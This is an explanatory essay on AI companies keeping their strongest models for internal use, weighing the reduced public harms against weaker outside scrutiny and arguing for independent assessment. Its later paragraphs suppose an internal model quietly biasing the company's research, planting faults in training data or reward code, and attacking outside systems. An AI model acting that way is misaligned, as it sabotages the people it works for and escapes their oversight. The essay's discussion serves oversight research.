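Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop at the internal stage. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Staff are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think companies should stop training new ones. One possible compromise is to give outsiders access through products for business, science and other fields without handing over the model's full capabilities.

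Companies already have internal models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses one that Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have held it back because it is specialised for internal work, because it is dangerous, or because it could help competitors move faster.

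Keeping a model internal protects the public from many direct harms. Criminals can't ask it for help with an attack, and it can't encourage the delusions of people who can't talk to it. The developer loses the feedback from public use, but much of that feedback would have been about harms that now don't occur.

The remaining harms come from a very capable model working inside an AI company, and internal monitoring and staff reports are better than public use for finding them. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The model may write training data, reward code or experiments for models that the public will use. A subtle fault could then spread to a released model, and its developer would have to trace it back through a system that no outsider has used.

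Outsiders would also have fewer chances to notice what the company has missed. Outsiders reported the German wiki and were the first to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. They can still notice when an internal model attacks their systems, but not when it quietly biases the company's research.

Outside assessors can replace some of this scrutiny. METR saw internal data on Anthropic's research, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Publishing such evidence lets thousands of people debate it, rather than only the few who have seen it. A company that keeps its strongest models internal should therefore let several independent groups use them for long, realistic tasks and publish the faults they find, even when the company has to withhold the methods.
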